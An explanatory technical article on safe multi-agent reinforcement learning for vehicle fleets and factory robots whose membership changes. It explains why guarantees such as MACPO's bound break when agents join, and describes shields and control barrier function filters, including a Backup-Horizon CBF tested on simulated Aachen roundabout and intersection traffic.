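# Safe multi-agent learning for vehicle fleets and robotic factories that change over time

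## What does it mean for a changing group of machines to learn safely?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning (SafeMARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several machines learn by trial and error in a shared environment, under stated limits on how much danger they may cause. Researchers have proposed it for driverless cars, drones and teams of robots. Its standard models describe a group whose members and surroundings stay the same, which is rarely true of machines in use.

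Waymo's robotaxi fleet is a changing group of machines, whether or not its vehicles learn from one another. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, introduced a new van, the Ojai, alongside its Jaguar I-Pace cars. The Ojai has 13 cameras, five lidars (laser range sensors) and six radars, while the Jaguar has 29 cameras (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*, 2026). About 100 Ojais joined a fleet of nearly 4,000 vehicles (ABC Color, *Waymo empieza las pruebas del robotaxi Ojai*, 2026, citing CNBC), and by August there were about 300 (ABC Color, *Waymo estrena en EE.UU. sus nuevos robotaxis Ojai*, 2026). Vehicles with different sensors now meet at the same junctions.

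Eight mobile robots in a factory might carry parts from a storeroom to an assembly line. They trained together, and each has adapted its behaviour to the other seven. Robot 3, for instance, slows down at the corner where robot 5 usually comes out. The plant then adds a ninth robot that none of the eight has encountered before.

### Learning under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here a single vehicle or robot) observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward, which is higher when the action serves the task better. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

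Nothing in that procedure prevents the agent from acting dangerously. A designer can subtract points for a collision, but the agent then trades collisions against speed at the rate the designer chose. The usual alternative is to measure danger separately from reward. The agent also receives a cost, a number that counts unsafe events, and the designer sets a cost limit, the most cost a policy may incur. Eitan Altman laid the mathematical foundation for this approach in a 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the field's standard formulation.

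A constrained Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It has a reward function $r$, cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ with limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later events count for less. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

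$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the ways a run under policy $\pi$ can turn out. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average, while keeping the average total of each kind of cost over a run at or below its limit. $P$ does not depend on time, so the same action in the same situation has the same odds on Friday as it had on Monday. A changing group violates this assumption, which is called stationarity.

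With several agents the model becomes a constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, define one for a fixed set of agents $\{1,\dots,n\}$ that share a single reward. Each agent $i$ has its own policy, its own cost functions $C^i_j$ and its own limits $c^i_j$, and the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, C^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i_j \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and each of its costs } j.$$

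Agent $i$'s cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action. Other agents still affect the sum of its costs, because their actions help determine the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic it causes can create hazards a little later. They also describe two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of each other, when either decision would be safe on its own.

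Other versions divide the responsibility differently. *SafeDiSTL*, a method from October 2026, gives the whole team one cost function and one budget per episode, so the constraint does not specify which agent should hold back. In either version, the joint action is a list with one entry per agent, and the number of entries is part of the problem's definition, so a problem defined for eight robots has no entry for a ninth.

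### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average, so it can still allow crashes. For example, a robotaxi that has to turn across oncoming traffic never collides if it waits for a wide gap, but going at once saves half a minute and causes a collision one time in 50. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, every other outcome has a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per turn.

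Always going at once has an expected cost of 0.02, which is over the limit. Always waiting is slow but allowed, since its expected cost is 0. The best policy within the limit chooses at random, going at once on half the turns and waiting on the other half, for an expected cost of ½ × 0.02 = 0.01. This policy meets its constraint exactly, and it causes about ten collisions over 1,000 turns.

The coin toss in the example follows from the theory. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to choose randomly between actions to reach its limits exactly. The optimiser will use all the danger the limit permits if doing so earns more reward. Discounting can loosen the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 300 steps into a run adds only $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, to the discounted cost, compared with 1 for the same collision at the start.

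An every-step constraint instead requires $c(s_t,a_t)\le d$ at each time $t$, for every random outcome. For a car, it might require that the distance to the nearest obstacle never fall below $d_{\text{safe}}$. Under such a rule, the robotaxi at the junction can only wait. A designer can also choose an intermediate constraint, such as a cap on the probability that a run ends in failure. This is equivalent to an expected-cost limit, apart from the discounting, if entering a failure state costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Another option is to cap the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs, which gives rare disasters more weight.

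The strict version is not always required because it makes learning much harder. The policy has to stay inside the safe region regardless of randomness, and a learner that has never seen the edge of that region has little information about where it lies. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such constraints from outside the policy, for instance with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it where needed. The survey assumes expected cost unless it states otherwise, as do most of the algorithms it covers.

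A paper with "safe" in its title may therefore use either hard or soft constraints, and recent work includes both. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) requires every agent to satisfy its constraints at every timestep, and defines them on what that agent can observe locally. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses soft constraints, which allow some violations, because a hard constraint would require the agent never to forget any safety-critical behaviour. That is difficult for a system that overwrites old skills as it learns new ones.

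### Learning partners and a changing world

Non-stationarity means that the same action in the same situation no longer has the same consequences. In a group of learning machines, it has two sources that need to be handled differently.

One source is the other agents' learning. From where a single agent stands, its fellows are part of the environment. The transition function that agent $i$ experiences is

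$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. When the others update $\pi_{-i}$, the agent's own $P_i$ shifts, although the physics in $P$ is what it always was. If robot 5 learns to take the corner faster, robot 3's old speed at that corner becomes riskier, and robot 3 has done nothing differently.

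The other source is a change in the group or in the world itself. A ninth robot changes the list of agents, and a wet floor changes $P$. A new traffic rule changes the cost function, because a manoeuvre that used to be allowed now counts as a violation.

An operator can stop the drift caused by learning by freezing every policy, and many deployed systems could run that way indefinitely if nothing else changed. But freezing does not help when a ninth robot joins or the floor gets wet, and it may make matters worse, because the frozen policies still act as if the old conditions held. Once the agents resume learning to adapt, each one's changing behavior alters the conditions the others are learning from, so an outside change also brings back the drift caused by learning.

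### Three kinds of openness

Researchers call a multi-agent system open when its agents, their tasks or their capabilities change during operation. *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) distinguishes agent openness, where machines join or leave; task openness, where jobs appear or vanish; and type openness, where the machines' capabilities change. Its running example is a team of firefighting robots that withdraw to recharge when they run out of suppressant and leave permanently if they break down.

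The arrival of the Ojai is agent openness under the definitions on the website of the research project OASYS (for "open agent systems"), because the Ojais are newcomers with fixed equipment of their own. It is easily confused with type openness because the vehicle is of a new type and the mix of capabilities in the fleet shifts in both cases. Type openness, however, concerns individuals that stay in the system and change. A software update that altered how the older Jaguars drive would be an example. The same fleet has also experienced task openness. Waymo suspended its service on US freeways in May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the vehicles lost a job they had been doing.

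On the factory floor, the ninth robot is a simple example of agent openness. A new product that needs new delivery routes would be task openness, and a robot whose brakes wear down would be type openness.

*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) divides the categories further. It separates permanent turnover from temporary absence, as when a robot leaves to charge and returns an hour later with no record of what the group did in the meantime. It also argues that a change of capability resembles turnover, because it alters the agent's role in the team. To its neighbours, a robot with worn brakes is in effect a different robot, even though no new robot has joined.

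Changed traffic rules and wet floors fit this scheme less well because the three kinds classify what happens to the agents and their jobs, and a new speed limit can leave both unchanged.

### Training together, acting alone

A common way to train a cooperating group is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central component called the critic receives the state of the whole group and estimates how much reward will follow from it. Training uses these estimates to improve each agent's actor, the network that holds its policy. In operation, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic.

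*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for teams whose members and tasks both change. Its critic takes as input a graph of all the agents and tasks present at that moment, and only the actors run after training.

The labour is divided for practical reasons. A central controller would have to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions. Eight robots with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions, and a ninth robot raises the figure to 1,953,125. The controller would also need to receive every agent's state at every moment, over a radio link that may fail.

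This arrangement is awkward for safety, though, because the critic that evaluates the whole group exists only during training, and the group changes during operation. When the ninth robot joins, each of the original eight has to respond to it using its own sensors and a policy that the critic helped train for a group of eight.

### The open problem

The April 2026 version of the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, which first appeared in May 2025, still lists five open research problems, three of them about multiple agents. The last concerns systems that operate for a long time while their environment or membership changes, such as a fleet of autonomous vehicles that meets new vehicle types or traffic rules, or a robotic factory that adds and removes robots. Kushwaha and colleagues argue that the field needs algorithms that can adapt to changes "in the environment or agent population, while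 preserving safety".

Kushwaha and colleagues give several reasons why this is hard. The convergence arguments for most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a stationary world. If a change makes a trained policy unsafe, the agent has to detect this and correct it quickly, "ideally without catastrophic failure during the transition". The word "ideally" implies that such failure may not always be avoidable. The transition lasts from the change until the agents have adapted to it, and a robotaxi may well have passengers on board throughout. In a group, each agent's correction also changes the conditions that the other agents have to adapt to.

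The survey finds that little had been tried. It names robust safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep a policy safe when the model of the world is somewhat wrong, and cites work on changing conditions by Chen and others (2021) and Coursey and others (2025). It also mentions a 2020 attempt by Grbic and Risi to meta-learn a safety critic, which means training it on many situations so that it can judge a new one quickly. Kushwaha and colleagues present none of these as a multi-agent method, but they expect progress on a related problem, learning without any violations along the way, to carry over.

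Newer papers each address part of the problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* combines cost constraints with a changing environment, but for only one agent. *PLATO* has a team that changes while it works, but its game has rewards and no cost limits. *SafeDiSTL* has a team and a cost limit, but the team always has $N$ members.

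## Why does a change in the group break the guarantees of existing algorithms?

A safety guarantee in SafeMARL is a theorem that holds only under its assumptions. The main algorithms date from 2021 to 2024 and still serve as baselines for newer work such as *SafeDiSTL*, which uses two of them. The algorithms make different assumptions, so an additional robot, a worn brake or a new traffic rule affects each one differently.

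### How MACPO limits the cost of learning

Gu and colleagues built Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) for their constrained Markov game. A journal version followed in 2023. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts MACPO as the first safe multi-agent algorithm that learns without a model of the environment.

In MACPO the agents update their policies one after another, in a random order that changes every round. Each agent looks for the policy that earns the team the most reward, given the changes its colleagues have just made. It may only consider policies close to its present one, and only those that keep costs within their limits according to this inequality:

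$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}})\;\le\; J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi})+L^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\bar{\pi}^i)+\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar{\pi}^h),\qquad \nu^i_j=\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}.$$

The left side is agent $i$'s expected total cost of type $j$ after the whole group switches from its old policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to its new ones $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$. The first term on the right is the same cost before the update, which the group can estimate from experience.

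The second term, the surrogate $L$, estimates how agent $i$'s own change will alter its cost, assuming the group keeps meeting the same situations as before. It uses the cost advantage $A$, which is how much more cost an action leads to than the agent's average choice in that situation.

That assumption is slightly false, because changed policies lead the group into different situations. The third term covers this error by adding up how far each agent's policy has moved, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The superscript "max" means that the divergence is taken in the situation where the two policies differ most. The sum runs over all the agents because Gu and colleagues apply a known bound for a single learner to the whole group, and the agents choose their actions independently,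 so their divergences add up.

The weight $\nu$ is large. With a discount factor of 0.99, costs matter for roughly $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ steps ahead, and the formula contains the square of that number. It also contains $A_{\max}$, the largest absolute cost advantage of any action in any situation. If $A_{\max}=1$, then $\nu = 4\times 0.99/0.01^2 = 39{,}600$.

If an agent's cost is one unit below its limit and the surrogate is zero, the divergences of the whole group may add up to at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. If ten agents share this total equally, each may have a divergence of about 0.0000025, and with twenty agents, half that. In the group of ten, an agent that is equally likely to wait or go could then raise its probability of going to about 50.1%.

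The theorem guarantees that the next joint policy will respect every limit only if the current one does. If a change in the group or the world pushes one agent over its limit, the formula for the permitted step size can turn negative, which leaves the agents that update before that agent with no permitted step. MACPO then uses a recovery step that reduces the violation and ignores the reward, but the theorem does not bound how far or for how long the group may exceed its limits in the meantime.

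The practical version of MACPO also allows much larger policy changes than the theorem supports. Checking the divergence in every possible situation is impractical for neural networks, so Gu and colleagues limit the average divergence instead, to 0.0065 for simulated walking robots and 0.001 for robot arms. With the weight of 39,600 from the example, a single agent's change of 0.0065 would raise the guaranteed ceiling on cost by about 257, whereas the cost limits in the main walking tasks were between 0.2 and 5. *SafeDiSTL* adds that practical updates also depart from the theory because of sampling error and local approximations, so they do not guarantee that every run respects the constraint.

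The evidence that MACPO works is therefore mostly experimental. Gu and colleagues tested it on robots whose body parts act as separate agents. In one task, four agents each move two joints of a four-legged "ant" along a corridor, and a step costs 1 if the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. Other tasks divide two robot arms among as many as 14 agents. Over five random seeds, MACPO started from unsafe policies and brought costs to zero or nearly zero, while three algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. The number of agents stayed fixed in every task, because a body part cannot leave the robot during a run.

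### A newcomer has no term in the bound

Each term in the inequality's sum compares an agent's new policy with its old one. The factory's ninth robot has no old policy in this group, so the sum has no term for it. The other eight robots cannot add one because they do not know how the newcomer behaves.

Modeling robot 9 as permanently parked before it arrived, so that its arrival is just a policy update, does not give a useful bound. Suppose the robot now stays put half the time in every situation. The divergence from "always parked" is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the penalty is about 27,000. If each step's cost is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so a ceiling of 27,000 is useless. If the robot always moves in even one situation, the divergence is infinite. This approach also fails for a departure, because the divergence is infinite for any robot that used to move.

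Other changes do not affect the sum. A robot with worn brakes still has the same policy, so its divergence is zero, even though its costs may have risen. The inequality compares two sets of policies in the same environment, but worn brakes or a wet floor change the environment. A new traffic rule replaces the cost function, so the group's old cost estimates are for a rule that no longer applies.

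The group can measure its costs again, but only by running the outdated policies long enough to estimate an average. For a limit of one collision in 100 turns, as in the robotaxi example above, this takes at least several hundred turns.

### More vehicles, many more pairs

The bound depends on the number of agents, but collisions happen between pairs. A fleet of $n$ vehicles has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could collide, which is 45 pairs for ten vehicles, 55 for eleven and 190 for twenty. If one collision budget is divided equally among all pairs, growing the fleet from ten vehicles to twenty cuts each pair's share from 1/45 of the budget to 1/190.

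Some algorithms have separate components for each pair of agents. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network for each collision constraint to predict how the group's actions would affect it. A safety layer then replaced the proposed actions with the nearest ones the networks predicted to be safe. Three agents needed six networks because the method counted each pair twice, once from each agent's side. In runs of 8,000 episodes with safe starting positions and no disturbances, the researchers recorded no collisions.

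The same design would need 90 networks for ten vehicles and 110 for eleven. Adding an eleventh vehicle would require training 20 new networks, and the existing 90 would have inputs and outputs of the wrong size.

### A penalty that rises after the violations

Gu and colleagues also proposed a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which needs less computation. It subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the price of violating the constraint. The usual rule for adjusting this price is

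$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

A group that uses this rule becomes more careful only after it breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, a newcomer raises the cost to 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.001. Each update then adds 0.002 to the price. If the enlarged group needs a price that is higher by 1, it would take 500 updates at this rate, and it takes more in practice because the increments shrink as the cost falls. The group stays over its limit throughout, and each update needs fresh experience of the new conditions.

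Quiet periods have the opposite effect. If traffic is light for months and safety costs stay well below the limit, continued training lowers the Lagrange multiplier, so the group is less cautious when something changes. If the operator has frozen the policies, the multiplier has no effect, since it only influences behaviour through training.

The version that Gu and colleagues tested takes five gradient steps per update, and they concede that this can be too few to satisfy the constraint early in training. They report that the method soon stabilises and then stays in the safe region. However, their code page includes demonstrations of MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO on the same ant task, and they label the first unsafe and the second safe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* also notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

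### Ignoring distant vehicles

A robotaxi in one district has little reason to track every car in another. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore avoids a critic that needs the state of the whole group. It treats the agents as a network in which each agent's policy depends only on agents within $\kappa$ hops, where direct neighbours are one hop away and their neighbours are two. Zhang and colleagues prove that the group can still improve its reward and meet its safety constraints if the agents update in sequence, as in MACPO.

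The approach relies on influence fading with distance. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) assumes, for a related algorithm, that the error from ignoring everything beyond $\kappa$ hops shrinks in proportion to $\phi^\kappa$, where $\phi$ is a number below 1 that describes how quickly influence fades. With $\phi=0.5$ and three hops, this factor is 0.125. A larger neighbourhood reduces the error, but *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) notes that it also requires more communication and makes the agents' estimates less efficient.

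Most vehicles in a changing fleet could ignore a distant newcomer if influence kept fading at the same rate, but a new vehicle can change that rate. A slow, heavy truck on a busy road affects cars a long way behind it. If its arrival raises $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the factor for three hops roughly quadruples, from 0.125 to 0.512, although no car has changed its policy. A newcomer can also connect two groups that were far apart, which brings more agents into each neighbourhood than the policies learned to handle.

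The experiments do not test any of this. Zhang and colleagues used the same family of simulated robots as Gu and colleagues, with a fixed number of agents in each task. They found that performance improved considerably once $\kappa$ was at least 3, and in some tasks matched or exceeded that of MAPPO-Lagrangian. One of the tasks was the ant with four agents. In any connected network of four agents, three hops reach every agent, so a good result on that task is weak evidence that agents can safely ignore distant ones.

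### Shields computed in advance

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes before learning starts. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) computes shields from a safety rule written in a formal language and a coarse model of the environment. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds all the positions from which the agents can stay safe forever. During learning, the shield blocks any joint action that would take the agents out of this set, substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises the agents it overruled.

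The resulting guarantee is stronger than MACPO's because it holds at every step, including during training, as long as the coarse model is correct. In tests on four grid maps with two agents, a standard learning algorithm averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions after training without a shield, and none with one. Larger collision penalties were a poor substitute for a shield, since on two of the maps they caused simpler learners to stop heading for their destinations.

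The computation needed for one central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore also developed factored shields, each of which guards one area, such as a three-by-three block of cells. An agent can cross from one area to the next only if both shields allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. Over 20,000 training episodes with four agents, learners without shields collided about 207 times in one navigation task and 14,419 times in another, while learners with factored shields never collided in either.

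Factored shields come closest of the methods here to handling a changing group. Each shield is tied to an area rather than to particular agents, so it treats a ninth robot entering the area like any other robot crossing the border. It also works without access to the newcomer's policy, because it checks actions.

This works only if the designer sets the maximum number of agents per shield in advance and the newcomer moves as the coarse model expects. The newcomer must also be able to stop, because the fallback is to stay put. That is a reasonable requirement on a grid, but a van at motorway speed or a robot with worn brakes cannot meet it. In the experiments, agents moved between shields, but the total stayed at two or four, and no robot joined from outside.

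A new traffic rule requires a new shield. This is a modest obstacle for these small examples, because the program computed every shield within two minutes. But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the maps into areas by hand, so a change of layout would also need a person's attention.

Later work made shields more flexible. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes dynamic shields, which merge when agents come near each other and so reduce the need for communication. It also develops a learning method for groups whose dependencies do not form a loop. A convoy is such a group if each truck has to react only to the one in front. The dependencies form a loop at a junction where every car watches the others, and adding one car to a group can create such a loop.

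### Networks that accept any number of agents

One purely technical obstacle to changing the group is that a neural network built for the data of eight robots has no input for a ninth. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), a successor to MACPO, removes this obstacle with a graph network, which processes each neighbour's data in the same way and so does not depend on the number of neighbours. The paper claims that policies trained in small teams can work in larger ones without retraining.

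Its mathematical problem still has a fixed number of agents $N$, though, so a policy that can run in a team of nine does not necessarily have a guarantee for nine. How much this matters depends on the ninth robot. If it is the same model as the others and runs a copy of their policy, they have at least trained alongside that behaviour. If it comes from another manufacturer, the network can process its data immediately, but there is no bound on the costs that its behaviour may impose on the other eight.

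## Can a filter keep vehicles from colliding while their policies are still learning?

The guarantees of MACPO and similar methods depend on how much each policy changes, so every round of learning could break them. A safety filter avoids this dependence by correcting dangerous actions after the policy proposes them. If the filter works, the vehicles stay safe however poor the policy is, so the policy can keep learning.

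The shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues are filters of this kind, but their fallback is to stay in place, which a moving car cannot do. Filtering a car's actions is difficult mostly because the car needs distance to stop.

### Separating safety from performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows when this separation does not reduce performance. It defines the safe set as the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid catastrophic states forever. A perfect filter allows any action that keeps the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that does. The paper proves that an agent training behind such a filter never leaves the safe set and that standard learning algorithms still converge. In the long run, the resulting policy also earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

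The proof covers a single agent. It holds only if the same filter stays on after training and neither the dynamics nor the set of catastrophic states changes.

Perfect filters are also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact computation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. The car model used later in this section has five per car. In experiments with a small simulated car, they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods without a filter. Another version simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The obstacles in those tasks were fixed, so a stopped car stayed safe.

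### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Many filters for moving machines use a control barrier function (CBF). It assigns each state $x$ a safety margin $h(x)$, which is zero or more wherever the state is safe. For two cars, the margin could be the gap between them minus a required clearance. In discrete time, the filter imposes the condition

$$h(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1,$$

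where $k$ counts time steps and $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that one step may use up. With $\lambda=0.2$, a margin of 10 m may shrink to 8 m in the next step and to 6.4 m in the one after, but it can never become negative. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

In *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, Hegde and Bouroche designed such a filter for connected vehicles on a motorway. A multi-agent policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, and a conventional controller turns it into acceleration and steering. The filter then adds the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe.

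The margin $h$ is a CBF only if every safe state offers at least one action that meets the condition. When braking is limited, some states may offer none. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary car, brakes at 5 m/s² at most, and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, so it covers 1.5 m per step at full speed. With $\lambda=0.2$, the filter lets it continue at that speed as long as the margin is at least 7.5 m, because a fifth of 7.5 m is 1.5 m. If it continues from 7.5 m, the margin one step later is 6 m, and the next step may use up only 1.2 m. Full braking slows the car only to 14.5 m/s in that step, so it still covers 1.45 m, and no available action satisfies the condition. The car needed 22.5 m to stop, so it had to start braking 15 m before the filter would have required it.

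A smaller $\lambda$ would fix this example. With $\lambda=1/30$, the filter starts braking at a margin of 45 m, and braking at 5 m/s² is enough from there on. But 45 m is twice the stopping distance, which is a lot of road to keep free in city traffic, and a faster car would need an even smaller $\lambda$.

The one-step condition lacks recursive feasibility, which means that if a filter finds a safe action now, it will also find one at every later step. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that no general method produces a valid CBF when controls are limited, and that engineers often use unproven candidates anyway. Their Backup-Horizon CBF obtains recursive feasibility by looking ahead until every vehicle has stopped.

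### Looking ahead to a standstill

The method relies on a fixed backup manoeuvre that each vehicle can always carry out. Here the vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stops, while steering along the centre of its planned route. The manoeuvre depends only on the vehicle's own state and route, so anyone who knows these can predict it.

At every step, the filter predicts where all the vehicles would be if they started the backup manoeuvre now. For a car at 15 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the prediction covers 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. The filter then takes the smallest margin along the way, which Xu and colleagues call the backup value:

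$$B(x_k)=\min_{1\le t\le N} h(\bar{x}_{k+t}),$$

where $\bar{x}_{k+t}$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps of braking and $N$ is a number of steps by which every vehicle has stopped. There is one such value for each pair of vehicles and for each side of each vehicle's lane. If all of them are at least zero, everyone can still stop without touching anything.

The barrier condition now applies to this value instead of the present margin:

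$$B(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

Braking always satisfies the condition. If all the vehicles brake now, the prediction at the next step is the rest of the current one, and the smallest margin over fewer points cannot be smaller than before. Any other action that satisfies the condition leaves the backup value at zero or above, so the vehicles can still brake safely at the next step, where the same argument applies. The constraints cannot conflict, because braking satisfies all of them at once.

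A car at speed $v$ with braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. If two cars in the same lane both brake at 5 m/s², the rear car at 15 m/s needs 22.5 m and the car ahead at 10 m/s needs 10 m. The gap between them shrinks by 12.5 m, so it has to be at least 12.5 m plus the clearance when they start braking. Xu and colleagues use a clearance of 10 cm, which makes the minimum gap 12.6 m.

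With a gap of 20 m, the backup value is 7.4 m. Suppose the rear car's policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for one step while the car ahead keeps its speed. The backup value would fall to about 6 m, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the filter would allow this because the minimum is 3.7 m. With a gap of 13.6 m, the same acceleration would push the backup value below zero, so the filter would reduce the acceleration.

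This filter is stricter than the perfect one that Oh and colleagues describe. It rejects situations that a car could escape only by swerving, because its backup manoeuvre does not include swerving. Their proof that filtering does not reduce performance therefore does not apply to this filter, but the proof of safety does not depend on that result.

### Dividing a pair's margin between two vehicles

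The condition for a pair of vehicles involves both of their actions, but each vehicle must choose its own without knowing the other's. Xu and colleagues solve this by treating the permitted loss of margin as a total that the two vehicles share. If the gap between two cars would shrink to 3 m while braking, not counting the clearance, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then 1.5 m must remain and the cars may together use up the other 1.5 m.

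Each car may deviate from its own predicted braking path, towards the other car, by at most its share of the budget. The shares add up to one, and the approaching car gets more because an equal split would waste part of the budget on a car that is driving away. Under the formula, a car following another whose centre is three car lengths ahead receives 80 per cent, or 1.2 m in this example, and the leader receives 0.3 m.

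The proof depends on both cars measuring their deviations along the same fixed line, which runs between their predicted positions. In an earlier method, each vehicle keeps its distance from the other's predicted braking path, but this does not guarantee a minimum distance between them when both deviate at once.

At each step, a vehicle needs one message from each neighbour giving that neighbour's state and route. It can ignore any vehicle too far away to reach before both have stopped. The vehicle then solves a simplified version of its problem, with straight lines in place of the curved constraints, and checks the result against the original constraints at every predicted step. If the result fails, the vehicle adds the violated constraints and tries again, up to three times. If those attempts also fail, it brakes, which always passes the check.

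The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The vehicles move exactly as a simple model predicts. It merges each pair of wheels into one and updates the position every 0.1 seconds. The guarantee applies only at these moments, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 m between them.
- Everyone can still stop safely at the start, and any vehicle that arrives later leaves this true.
- All vehicles cooperate and share their states, routes and technical data over a radio link with no delays or lost messages.

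Hegde and Bouroche also assume perfect communication and a road with only connected vehicles.

None of the assumptions concerns the policies, and the backup condition includes nothing like the sum of policy changes in MACPO's bound. Every night, robot 5 could therefore learn a new way to take the corner without affecting robot 3's guarantee, as long as both robots run the filter and the model still describes them.

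### Tests on a roundabout and an intersection

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, using maps of a roundabout and an intersection without traffic lights, both in Aachen, Germany. They ran 16 vehicles on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection.

The first policies were trained without a filter. The safest of them, which were penalised whenever an action violated the backup condition, collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on. On the other map, which had a different road layout, they collided 0.59 times per kilometre.

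To compare the filters, the researchers chose ten policies from early in training that drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove three times on each of the two maps, for one simulated minute per run, giving 60 runs per filter. The competing filters included some with a one-step condition, an older backup filter with a fixed look-ahead, and model predictive shielding, which applies full braking whenever a proposed action fails the check. All of them could fall back on the same braking manoeuvre, and the researchers tuned each filter's settings.

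| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which safe braking was no longer certain | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition, same margins as Backup-Horizon CBF | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best rival with a one-step condition | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Older backup filter | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
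| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

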